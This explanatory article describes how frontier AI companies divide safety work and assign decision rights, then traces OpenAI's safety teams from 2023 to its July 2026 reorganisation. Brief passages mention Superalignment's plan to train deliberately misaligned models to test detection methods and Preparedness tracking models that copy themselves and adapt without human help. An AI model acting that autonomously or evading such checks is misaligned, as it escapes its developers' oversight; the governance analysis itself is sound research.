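# Who is in charge of safety at frontier AI companies: reporting lines, decision rights and interim heads

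## How safety work is divided and who can decide what

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. All of them employ people whose job is to keep the models from doing serious harm. Where these people sit in the management hierarchy affects what they learn, whom they can tell and whether they can hold up a release. The issue made the news in July 2026, when OpenAI decided to put its safety teams under research, with an interim head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists a series of senior departures from the company's safety and alignment teams around the same time.

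### Kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, including models more capable than today's. Their results may matter only for a model two generations away. Safeguards and evaluations staff work on models that are released or close to release. They train a model to refuse certain requests, build filters that catch dangerous questions and answers, and measure how often the refusals and filters fail. Severe-risk testers check whether a model could give real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or could speed up AI research. Content and usage policy staff write the rules for customers and close the accounts of people who break them. Security engineers guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model.

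A company can have good reasons for placing these groups in different departments. Alignment researchers need early versions of a model and a lot of computing time, which is a reason to put them in the research department. Safeguards have to fit the product. Usage policy overlaps with law and public affairs, and security is an older field that often has its own chief. Some of this work is also much more mature than the rest. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 74% for security measures, 40% for safeguards against misuse, and 30% for measures to keep a model under its developer's control, where the median was 6%.

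When safety work is spread across several groups, there may be no one who oversees all of it. Stelling and colleagues found no company with an established central function to coordinate all its risk management, and at most of the twelve companies, several people seemed to share responsibility for carrying out the policy. A "head of safety" may therefore run one of these groups or four of them.

### Frontier safety frameworks

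The policies in that study are frontier safety frameworks, published documents in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework, that four more joined later, and that twelve had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

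Most frameworks work as if-then rules. The company sets a threshold for a capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model crosses it, certain safeguards must be in place before release. If they fall short, the company holds the release or, in graver cases, stops development. Of the twelve frameworks, METR counts nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. All twelve have a passage on accountability, which is the place to look for decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to settle questions such as whether to release a model.

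The wording tends to be loosest for the most important actions, including pausing, where Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". They gave overall scores ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, measured against a demanding standard. Most of the policies they scored date from 2025, and some are no longer current. Anthropic replaced its policy during the study.

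### Five powers

To be "in charge of safety" can mean any of the following:

1. To be informed: the holder receives the test results and the release plan.
2. To advise: the holder makes a recommendation, which the decision-maker may reject.
3. To decide: the holder's approval settles the question.
4. To veto: the holder can stop a release or training run that others with authority want to go ahead, but cannot order one.
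5. To hear an appeal: someone who has lost the argument can bring it to the holder, who can reverse the result.

Companies assign decision rights very differently, as the excerpts METR collected show. At Amazon, the team that runs the tests must report any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership, not the testing team, then approves the safeguards and weighs the evidence in a go/no-go decision. At Microsoft, staff write a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, accept or reject it. At Cohere, the chief executive has delegated to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe.

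At Naver, the South Korean internet company, a working group determines which risks to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. The working group has no say in that decision, but any risk it leaves out never reaches the board or the committee. This power to filter risks, which is not on the list above, can matter more than a right to advise.

Clear veto rights are hard to find. NVIDIA comes close, with separate risk teams that have "the authority and expertise to intervene" in development timelines and product launches, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company does not specify the exact roles. They scored ten of the twelve companies in their study at 50% or better for having a protocol for go/no-go decisions, yet still judged it unclear who has final decision or veto rights. These findings are compatible because a company can describe the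 steps that lead to a release, and name "leadership" as the body that takes the last step, without stating whether anybody may stop the release.

What a decision right covers also matters. A right to block a model's public release does not stop staff who are already using the model inside the company. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe that outside checks largely miss the risks of internal use.

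### Reporting lines and vice-presidents

A reporting line is the chain of managers from a team up to the chief executive or the board. At an American technology company, a vice-president usually runs a department and is one or two levels below the chief executive. The vice-president has a large say in whom the department hires, promotes and dismisses, and divides its budget, which at an AI company includes the computing time that every experiment needs. The vice-president also ranks the department's priorities and has regular access to the top executives, who therefore often hear a safety team's bad news in a vice-president's words.

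None of this is a decision right. A fairly junior employee can hold a written veto, while a vice-president for safety may have only a right to advise. But a decision right is less useful to someone who expects to be punished for using it. This is why structural independence matters, meaning the degree to which safety staff's pay, budget, promotion and dismissal are outside the control of the people whose work they judge.

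### The three lines model

Other industries have a standard way to divide risk work, called the three lines model. Its best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line makes the product and owns the risks that come with it. The second line provides expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and gives the board its own view of whether the other two are doing their jobs. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a new version dated 8 July 2026, which keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

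*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) assigns roles at an AI developer to three lines. The first line consists of research leads and product managers, with the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer above them. Risk management, legal and compliance staff form the second line. A chief risk officer is responsible for the risk management process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, while a chief compliance officer or chief legal officer heads the legal and compliance team. Internal audit, the third line, reports to the board's audit committee. A team's line depends on its powers, so lawyers belong to the second line if they only write opinions but to the first if they are actually responsible for compliance.

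Schuett thought that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work, but that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should arguably not give them that responsibility. An alignment team is particularly hard to place because it improves the product, which is first-line work, but is also among the groups best able to judge when the product isn't good enough. Stelling and colleagues also could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the only dedicated executive risk officer they found, belongs to the first line or the second.

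In Mims's summary of the 2026 text, second-line staff monitor and challenge, and internal auditors make no management decisions. The model gives neither group a veto, and the auditors' influence comes from their access to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that auditors could find ineffective risk practices and give directors a more accurate picture than executives do. He concedes that audit adds friction and that senior management can capture the auditors.

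The model is widely used. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, covering 166 countries, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model worked at organisations that followed it. Yet he could find no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, only studies of internal audit on its own. In one of these, a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people who seek profit and often lack the expertise to challenge them. They also say that when several groups share responsibility, it can happen that none of them takes it. Schuett replies that most of this depends on how a company sets up the model, which is reasonable but makes the model very hard to refute.

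AI developers have adopted little internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on it. Gomez and colleagues likewise see little evidence that anyone gives AI companies assurance about governance, as opposed to tests of particular models. They propose audits of decision rights, escalation routes and override powers, which they expect to be cheap and slow to go out of date because such structures "change infrequently". OpenAI's changes to its structures in the summer of 2026 are a counterexample.

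### One test result in two companies

An invented case helps distinguish reporting lines from decision rights. A company plans to release a model in ten days. Its testers ask the model for help with a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The previous model gave a usable answer in 2 of 50 attempts. The new one does so in 14, above the company framework's threshold of 10. With the safeguards on, the number drops to 4, but one tester raises it to 11 after two days of trying different phrasings.

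At the first company, Harrow, the head of safety reports to the head of research. She brings him the result the same afternoon. He understands the model better than any director does, and he can give her more computing time, a stronger filter or a week's delay. He has also promised the chief executive a release date. He decides that 4 is the relevant result because customers will only use the model with its safeguards on, and that two days of expert effort is not a realistic attack. He may be right. The chief executive reads in one line of a launch summary that the tests are complete and the safeguards effective. If the head of safety believes that 11 is the relevant result, she has to appeal within ten days to someone above the man who sets her pay and her team's budget.

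At Linden, the head of safety reports to the board's risk committee, and only the board can dismiss her. Her report reaches the committee unedited, with all four numbers and a recommendation to delay. But the directors work part-time and have never run such a test, so they ask the head of research for his opinion, and he gives a plausible explanation of why 4 is the number that counts. She may also get the 11 late or not at all, because her team depends on the researchers for access to the model. If they have come to see her as an inspector, she could receive it eight days later than her counterpart at Harrow. Schuett reports the more general complaint that the second line might not recognise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

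So far the reporting line has determined who hears the result, how soon, and what the person reporting it risks. It has not determined whether the release goes ahead. If Harrow's framework requires the head of safety's signature for any model past the threshold, the head of research must persuade her to sign or ask the chief executive to overrule her, and the release waits in the meantime. Linden's committee might have only a right to be informed. It would then read an excellent report but could not stop the model from going out on the tenth day.

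### How far to trust the evidence

AI companies seldom publish organisation charts, so claims about who reports to whom rest on six kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from most to least trustworthy. Sworn testimony ranks first because a witness who lies risks prosecution and usually faces questions from the other side. But testimony tends to come years after the events and covers only what the lawyers asked about, and a witness with a stake in the dispute is likely to remember events in their own favour.

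A published policy is the best evidence of what a company has committed to, but much weaker evidence of what it does. Stelling and colleagues stress that a company may do less than its policy promises, or more, since one that promises little in public may have stronger procedures internally. Policies also change, so the version and date matter.

Managers write memos for staff who will act on them, so a leaked memo is good evidence of the structure management intended on that day. But readers mostly see only what a journalist chose to report, and repeated coverage can make one memo look like several sources. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* both rely on Wired's account of a single memo. They disagree on the title of the executive who took over the safety teams. TNW gives her a newly created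 title, while ThePrint gives her an older one with wider duties.

A company is accountable for what its spokesperson says on the record, but the words need to be read literally. In August 2026 the technology news site TNW relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested for severe risks. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had strong research leaders for each risk area, all reporting to one head. These statements don't establish whether the team has its own manager and staff.

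Job advertisements are weaker evidence. They show that a company wanted to fill a post on a certain date, and sometimes to whom the post reports, but recruiters write them to attract people. In a posting reproduced in the news report *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, OpenAI says its Alignment team develops methods that enable AI to "robustly follow human intent". This statement of purpose doesn't specify the team's powers.

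A single unnamed source carries the least weight, since nobody outside the newsroom can judge what the person saw or wanted. Several unnamed sources who agree can outweigh a spokesperson's denial if the outlet asked the company to respond to their account. Unnamed sources are also often the only people who will describe an internal disagreement.

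## OpenAI from 2023 to early 2026: specialised safety teams created and closed

In the first half of 2023 OpenAI had an alignment team under Jan Leike and a trust and safety division under Dave Willner, who stepped down in July. According to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relays a report by the technology news site The Information, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment. This account is simplified, because OpenAI had already announced Superalignment in July and drawn part of its staff from Leike's team, but OpenAI had divided its safety work among the three teams by December 2023.

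### Three teams at the end of 2023

Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) distinguishes the teams by the stage of the models they worked on. Safety Systems worked on models that customers were already using. Preparedness evaluated the most powerful models while OpenAI was developing and releasing them. Superalignment worked on future systems that would be more capable than people.

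Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor who led Preparedness, explained in a December 2023 talk how its work differed from that of two other safety teams (Madry, 2023, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*). He said that Safety Systems kept bad people from exploiting OpenAI's own products, while Superalignment worried about bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the broader question of what bad people could do with AI and how this would change over time.

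Neither division between the teams is exact. In October 2023, OpenAI announced that Preparedness would track four kinds of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. The last also concerned Superalignment, because a model that copies itself is acting on its own. OpenAI seems to have expected such overlaps. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required Preparedness to collect recommended safeguards from Safety Systems, Superalignment, Security and Policy Research, and include them in regular reports to an internal advisory group.

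The safety teams were small for the subjects they covered. Preparedness had four people in December 2023, including Madry. He told Axios that he expected it to grow to 15 to 20, which would make it about as large as each of the other two teams.

### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). The usual way to align a model at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards those they prefer. This method fails when the model's work is too difficult for people to judge. The team therefore wanted to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to have it do most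 of the remaining research.

The team needed ways to train and check such an AI researcher before anyone could rely on it. The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems' work, to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it in a model's internals, and to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would catch them.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board, co-led the Superalignment team with Leike, the head of alignment. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told him the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article based on half a dozen unnamed sources, that Sutskever never came back to work. Some reports said that he co-led the team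 remotely, but Kahn's sources said that he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. If they are right, the team lacked one of its two leaders for nearly six months while Sutskever formally remained at the company.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike followed within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). On 17 May Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever's farewell post, which Fortune (2024) quoted, was much warmer. He was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

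OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people by Kahn's count, into its broader research organisation. The company said it preferred this to keeping the researchers isolated, The Information reported. Several AI safety experts told the site that a separate team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic. The Information also wrote that critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

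Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. So OpenAI was changing its research priorities as well as its organisation chart. Anyone who moved from Superalignment to testing the next model was still doing safety work, but not the work OpenAI had founded the team to do ten months earlier.

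### The pledge of 20% of computing power

When it founded Superalignment, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. The pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so chips it bought later did not count. OpenAI pledged the compute to the research problem rather than to a team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. In October, OpenAI (2023) restated the pledge as something it planned to do, with June 2023 as the cut-off date.

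Kahn's sources said that Superalignment never received anything close to 20%. Its share came from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity between budget meetings, but the company routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

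Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends on how one reads the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by mid-2023. If the pledge meant 20 units spread evenly over four years, Superalignment was due a little over 4 units in the ten and a half months it existed. If it meant 20 units every year, the team was due more than 17. If OpenAI meant to hold most of the compute back for the fourth year, the team might have been due only 1 or 2. The team never got near 20%, but that is a clear breach only if the pledge meant 20 units every year.

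I would not rest the case against OpenAI on that percentage.

The refused requests are better evidence, because a company that intended to deliver the compute later had little reason to keep turning down a team so far below the promised total. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, the team lost any chance of getting the rest. Other teams may have used compute on the same problem, but OpenAI gave Kahn no figures.

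The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five backed Leike's public complaint that his team had been struggling for compute in its last months, and said access got worse after the November crisis. One said the shortage was there from the start. If the five are right, the loss of Sutskever probably explains much of the decline, since he was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its share. But if the shortage was there from the start, even Sutskever, a chief scientist with a board seat, could not get the team enough compute. Either way, the company had made a public promise to the team while other executives held the decision right over its compute.

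Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it claw back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that it was changing its paperwork. Still, people who left before then had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence is weak evidence that they were content.

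### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness, led a team focused on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that the company had disbanded his team and moved its work into other departments. Neither Obsolete nor TNW gives the team's founding date or size, or any reason from OpenAI for closing it other than Brundage's exit.

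In his departure announcement, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, had made a similar complaint in August. He described a chilling effect on research about the risks of AGI and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. Such limits are a serious constraint on people who can only advise, because publishing is one of the few things they can do when management ignores their advice.

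Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, became the team's head. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo says that it seems to have been. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* lends this some support by quoting OpenAI's description of a team working to make its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Mission Alignment started four months after Superalignment closed, was less than a third of its size and, according to Platformer, was meant to promote a mission rather than solve a technical problem. Superalignment's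 researchers had already gone elsewhere. It is doubtful that Mission Alignment took over much from the earlier team.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported that the company presented this as a routine reorganisation. OpenAI confirmed that the team's members had moved to other roles but did not disclose which teams they had joined.

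In his new role as chief futurist, Achiam no longer had a team of his own. He studied the risks and benefits of AI's rise and worked with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, on government regulation. On 8 July 2026 he announced that he would leave on 24 July. According to 莊's *OpenAI再失一名元老*, a report on a Taiwanese financial news site, he said that there was no particular reason, that he had been thinking about it for a long time and that the moment felt right. He added that people outside the leading laboratories can also contribute to safe AGI. OpenAI had not announced a successor when the report came out.

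### Who held the three senior posts

Teams opened and closed around three posts that lasted longer: head of alignment, head of safety systems and head of preparedness.

| Post | Holder | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of alignment | Jan Leike | In post by July 2023, to May 2024 | Public resignation |
| | John Schulman | 2024, to August 2024 | Left for Anthropic |
| | Mia Glaese | Start unclear; in post by July 2026 | Wider role in July 2026 |
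| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | To November 2024 | Left the company |
| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left; interim successor |
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | Silent reassignment |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Silent; no named successor |
| | Vacant | About March 2025 to February 2026 | Public job advertisement |
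| | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | |

Schulman, another cofounder, led alignment for at most about three months after Leike. Gizmodo identifies Glaese as a vice-president and head of alignment in July 2026 but does not give her start date, so it is unclear whether she followed Schulman directly or whether there was a gap or another head in between.

The succession at Safety Systems was more orderly. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* reports that he became head when Weng left. Obsolete says she left in November 2024, which would give Heidecke about 20 months in the post. TNW says he held it for two years, so he may have started before she left.

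The Preparedness team had the least stable leadership. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry from the team to research on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. Days later, several US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. Quiñonero Candela took over the team, while Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who had any power. That is one unnamed person's opinion, but it fits with how quietly the company replaced him.

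In April 2025 Quiñonero Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. Until then OpenAI had not said publicly that he had left his post as head of preparedness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Decisions about the necessary safeguards had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews evidence on severe risks. Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, under a system of rotating one-year terms.

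While the post was vacant, some of its functions had a named person in charge, but no single manager was responsible for the whole testing programme. OpenAI evidently came to want one again, because in December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its framework. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the advertisement placed the job inside the Safety Systems organisation. Two years earlier, Preparedness had been a separate team alongside Safety Systems. The new head would therefore have a longer reporting line, which presumably included the head of safety systems. Scandinaro took the job in February 2026, about eleven months after Quiñonero Candela had left it and about six months before the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team.

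The only handover these accounts describe as interim came in July 2026, when Heidecke left and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. In the earlier cases, OpenAI named a successor, said nothing, or left the post empty and divided the work among others.

Such turnover also affects the bodies meant to oversee safety. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, with members including Madry, Schulman and Weng. By the end of November, all three had left the roles that were presumably the reason for their appointment.

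### Whether the work continued elsewhere

OpenAI has responded to the departures fairly consistently. On 21 May 2024, days after closing Superalignment, OpenAI (2024) wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment in this work would only increase. A year later its spokesperson said much the same about preparedness, and in 2026 the company stressed that the members of Mission Alignment had new roles.

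In August 2024, Kokotajlo gave a less reassuring account to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, saying that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left. He thought those who left had not coordinated and were "just people sort of individually giving up". This is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he had left, and OpenAI did not confirm it. Goldman's article gives it some support by naming ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, while his figures imply about 14 departures.

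Kokotajlo's count must leave out most of the staff who worked on current models. Superalignment alone still had about 25 people in May, so a total of 30 leaves little room for Safety Systems or Preparedness. The count measures the loss of people who studied the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and is a poor guide to the size of OpenAI's safety staff overall. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought those risks were overhyped and presumably saw less to regret in the losses. Kokotajlo conceded part of OpenAI's point, saying that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

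The most direct evidence on the question comes from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. He testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI. Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* summarises him as saying that about 200 people worked on safety, across safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and several investigations teams. That is far more than in the three small teams of 2023, but the figure covers guardrails for current products and rules for model behaviour as well as long-term research, so it cannot be compared with Kokotajlo's 16. Asked about Superalignment and AGI Readiness, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of their research, but did not claim that they were doing all of it.

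## OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation: safety placed under research, with an interim head

Kolter's list of teams is the best available description of OpenAI's safety organisation before the July 2026 reorganisation. On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, until then vice-president of research and head of alignment. Wired had seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. According to PYMNTS's account of the memo, Glaese took on a new and larger job as vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

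Most of what is known about the change comes from that one article. Chen also gave Wired an on-the-record statement thanking Heidecke and welcoming a new chapter under "Mia Glaese's leadership across research and safety". That statement confirms Glaese's role, whereas Jain's interim title comes from the leaked memo. News reports gave Glaese two different titles. According to PYMNTS's version, she held one before the reorganisation and the other after it.

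### The safety groups before and after

In court, Kolter described what each group did, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a post from The Verge's coverage of the trial. The safety systems team worked on guardrails and evaluations, and the preparedness team handled the company's framework for severe risks. The alignment team helped train models to "align with human values". A model policy team developed the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and other teams focused on investigations.

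The post does not name the groups' managers, and its list makes the groups look more separate than they probably were. OpenAI's December 2025 job advertisement placed the head of preparedness in the Safety Systems organisation. TNW describes Heidecke's work as covering model alignment, rule-based reward systems and preparedness evaluations, so it overlapped with at least three of Kolter's groups. The reconstruction below combines these sources with the July memo and an August statement from OpenAI.

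| Group | In charge before 10 July 2026 | In charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Heidecke | Jain (interim), under Glaese |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, probably under Heidecke | Leads for each risk area, under Jain; Scandinaro's place unclear |
| Alignment | Glaese | Glaese, at least at first; under reorganisation in August |
| Model policy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Investigations | Not reported | Not reported |

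It is unclear how many of the roughly 200 people got a new boss. PYMNTS writes that the company's safety teams will report to Glaese, which could mean all 200 or so. Gizmodo refers more narrowly to the people who had worked under Heidecke. If Gizmodo is right, the alignment team stayed where it was, because Glaese already ran it, and the model policy and investigations teams moved only if they had reported to Heidecke.

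The structure changed again soon after the memo. In August, Axios mentioned a second Wired report, which described a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment, Glaese's own field, for OpenAI's most powerful models. Axios summarised the report in one sentence without explaining who was moving where, so the alignment row is the least certain of the first three in the table.

### Glaese's place in the hierarchy

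The phrase "safety reports to research" fits several quite different arrangements, depending on who is above Glaese and whom else she manages.

A newsletter post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, states that she reports to Chen but names no source. This is probably correct, because a vice-president of research would normally work for the chief research officer, and Chen announced her promotion and spoke for the company about it. But an executive can announce a colleague's new role without being her manager, and the news reports based on the memo do not give her reporting line.

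If it is right, Jain reports to Glaese, Glaese to Chen and presumably Chen to Altman. According to OpenAI, the person in charge of testing for cyber risks reports to Jain, so a warning from that person about a model would pass through three managers before it reached the chief executive.

Nobody has reported who Heidecke's boss was, so it isn't known whether this chain is longer than the old one. If he already reported to Chen, safety systems was under the research chief before July, and the reorganisation mainly put Glaese between safety systems and Chen. If he reported to Altman, or to an executive outside research, the company moved his teams into another department, and the head of safety systems lost a route to the top that didn't run through research. How much independence the safety teams lost in July depends largely on which of these is true. PYMNTS describes the aim as melding the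 safety and research teams, which suggests that they had been separate to some degree, but it doesn't show how high up the separation went.

Glaese's other duties matter about as much as whom she reports to. TNW writes that the restructuring merged the safety and research teams under a single leader, which would make her the head of all research. That seems inconsistent with Chen's position as chief research officer, and a vice-president of research need not run the whole department. If she manages only alignment research and the safety groups, safety staff work for someone whose entire job is to make models behave well, and any conflict with people who want to release a model sooner goes one level up, to Chen. If she also manages teams that make models more capable, she has to settle such conflicts inside her own department, and her superiors may never hear of them. Her background in alignment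 makes the first arrangement somewhat more likely, but the published accounts don't establish which is correct.

### Do Chen's reasons support this structure?

Chen wrote in the memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", which had greatly shortened release cycles, and that OpenAI therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In his statement to Wired, he said safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

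The account of the workload is plausible. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that the staff changes came right after the release of another model, GPT-5.6. But a heavier workload could also justify other structures. OpenAI could have put every safety group under a vice-president for safety who reported to Altman, or left the groups where they were and guaranteed them early access to models in training. Chen's reasons support the July structure only as far as they favour it over these two alternatives.

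Faster training gives some support to placing safety under research. When a company trains models more often, researchers make more decisions about training data and rewards, and many of these affect how a model will behave. Safety staff in the same department are likely to hear about such decisions sooner. Most of this advantage comes from access, though, and a company can grant access by rule. A faster pace also requires more testers and computing time, which a change of manager doesn't supply. Being close to the research leadership doesn't guarantee them either. OpenAI's chief scientist co-led the Superalignment team, and it still failed to get the compute it asked for.

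Shorter release cycles can be used to argue both for and against Chen's position. Suppose a full set of tests for severe risks takes three weeks. If a release cycle lasts twelve weeks, the testers can wait for a nearly finished model and still report in time. If it lasts four weeks, they have to start in the first week, on a version that the researchers are still changing, and later decide which tests to repeat. They can hardly do this well without working alongside those researchers, which supports Chen's position.

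But a short cycle also leaves less time to resolve a disagreement. If the tests end on a Friday and the launch is on Monday, a worried tester needs someone who can settle the matter over the weekend. An additional manager between the tester and the chief executive makes that harder. Short cycles therefore need both early involvement and a fast way to appeal, and the quoted parts of the memo offer only early involvement.

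Coordination is the best of the three reasons, but Chen could mean two things by it. He or she may have meant coordination among the safety groups themselves. Kolter lists four teams by name and some others, and Stelling and colleagues found that frontier AI companies generally lack a central function to coordinate their risk management. Putting the groups under one person addresses this, but that person could equally well work outside research. If Chen meant coordination between the safety groups and the people training the models, a shared manager in research makes more sense, because she can change both groups' schedules without negotiating with another department. The July structure may help with both kinds of coordination, and neither alternative would do so as directly.

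A shared manager can also make coordination too easy. When two departments with separate heads disagree about a launch date, the heads have to argue it out, and the people above them learn of the dispute. A shared manager can settle it without telling anybody. Whether this is efficient or dangerous depends on how often she is right and whether anyone checks her decisions. Chen's statement doesn't address this risk, and TNW reports critics' objection that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

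Chen promised the safety teams a role in "shaping" decisions. This is a right to advise earlier than before, which could matter a lot, because a tester can still get the training changed in its second week but can only ask for a delay two days before launch. In the quoted passages, though, he didn't promise that anyone in safety would make decisions or be able to stop anything.

He was also limited in what he could promise about products. According to PYMNTS, CNBC reported on the same day as Wired that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was taking over the ChatGPT product business from Fidji Simo, who had resigned as CEO of Applications because of a chronic illness. CNBC described Brockman as the new second-in-command. An early say in product and launch decisions would presumably require Brockman's cooperation as well as Chen's, but the accounts of the memo don't mention Brockman.

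### Heidecke's departure

OpenAI has not published a reason for Heidecke's exit, and press coverage does not report one from him. Knowing the order of events would help explain it. If OpenAI decided to put his teams under Glaese before he chose to leave, he may have objected to the plan or to his smaller role in it. If he resigned first, OpenAI may have used the vacancy to carry out a merger it already wanted.

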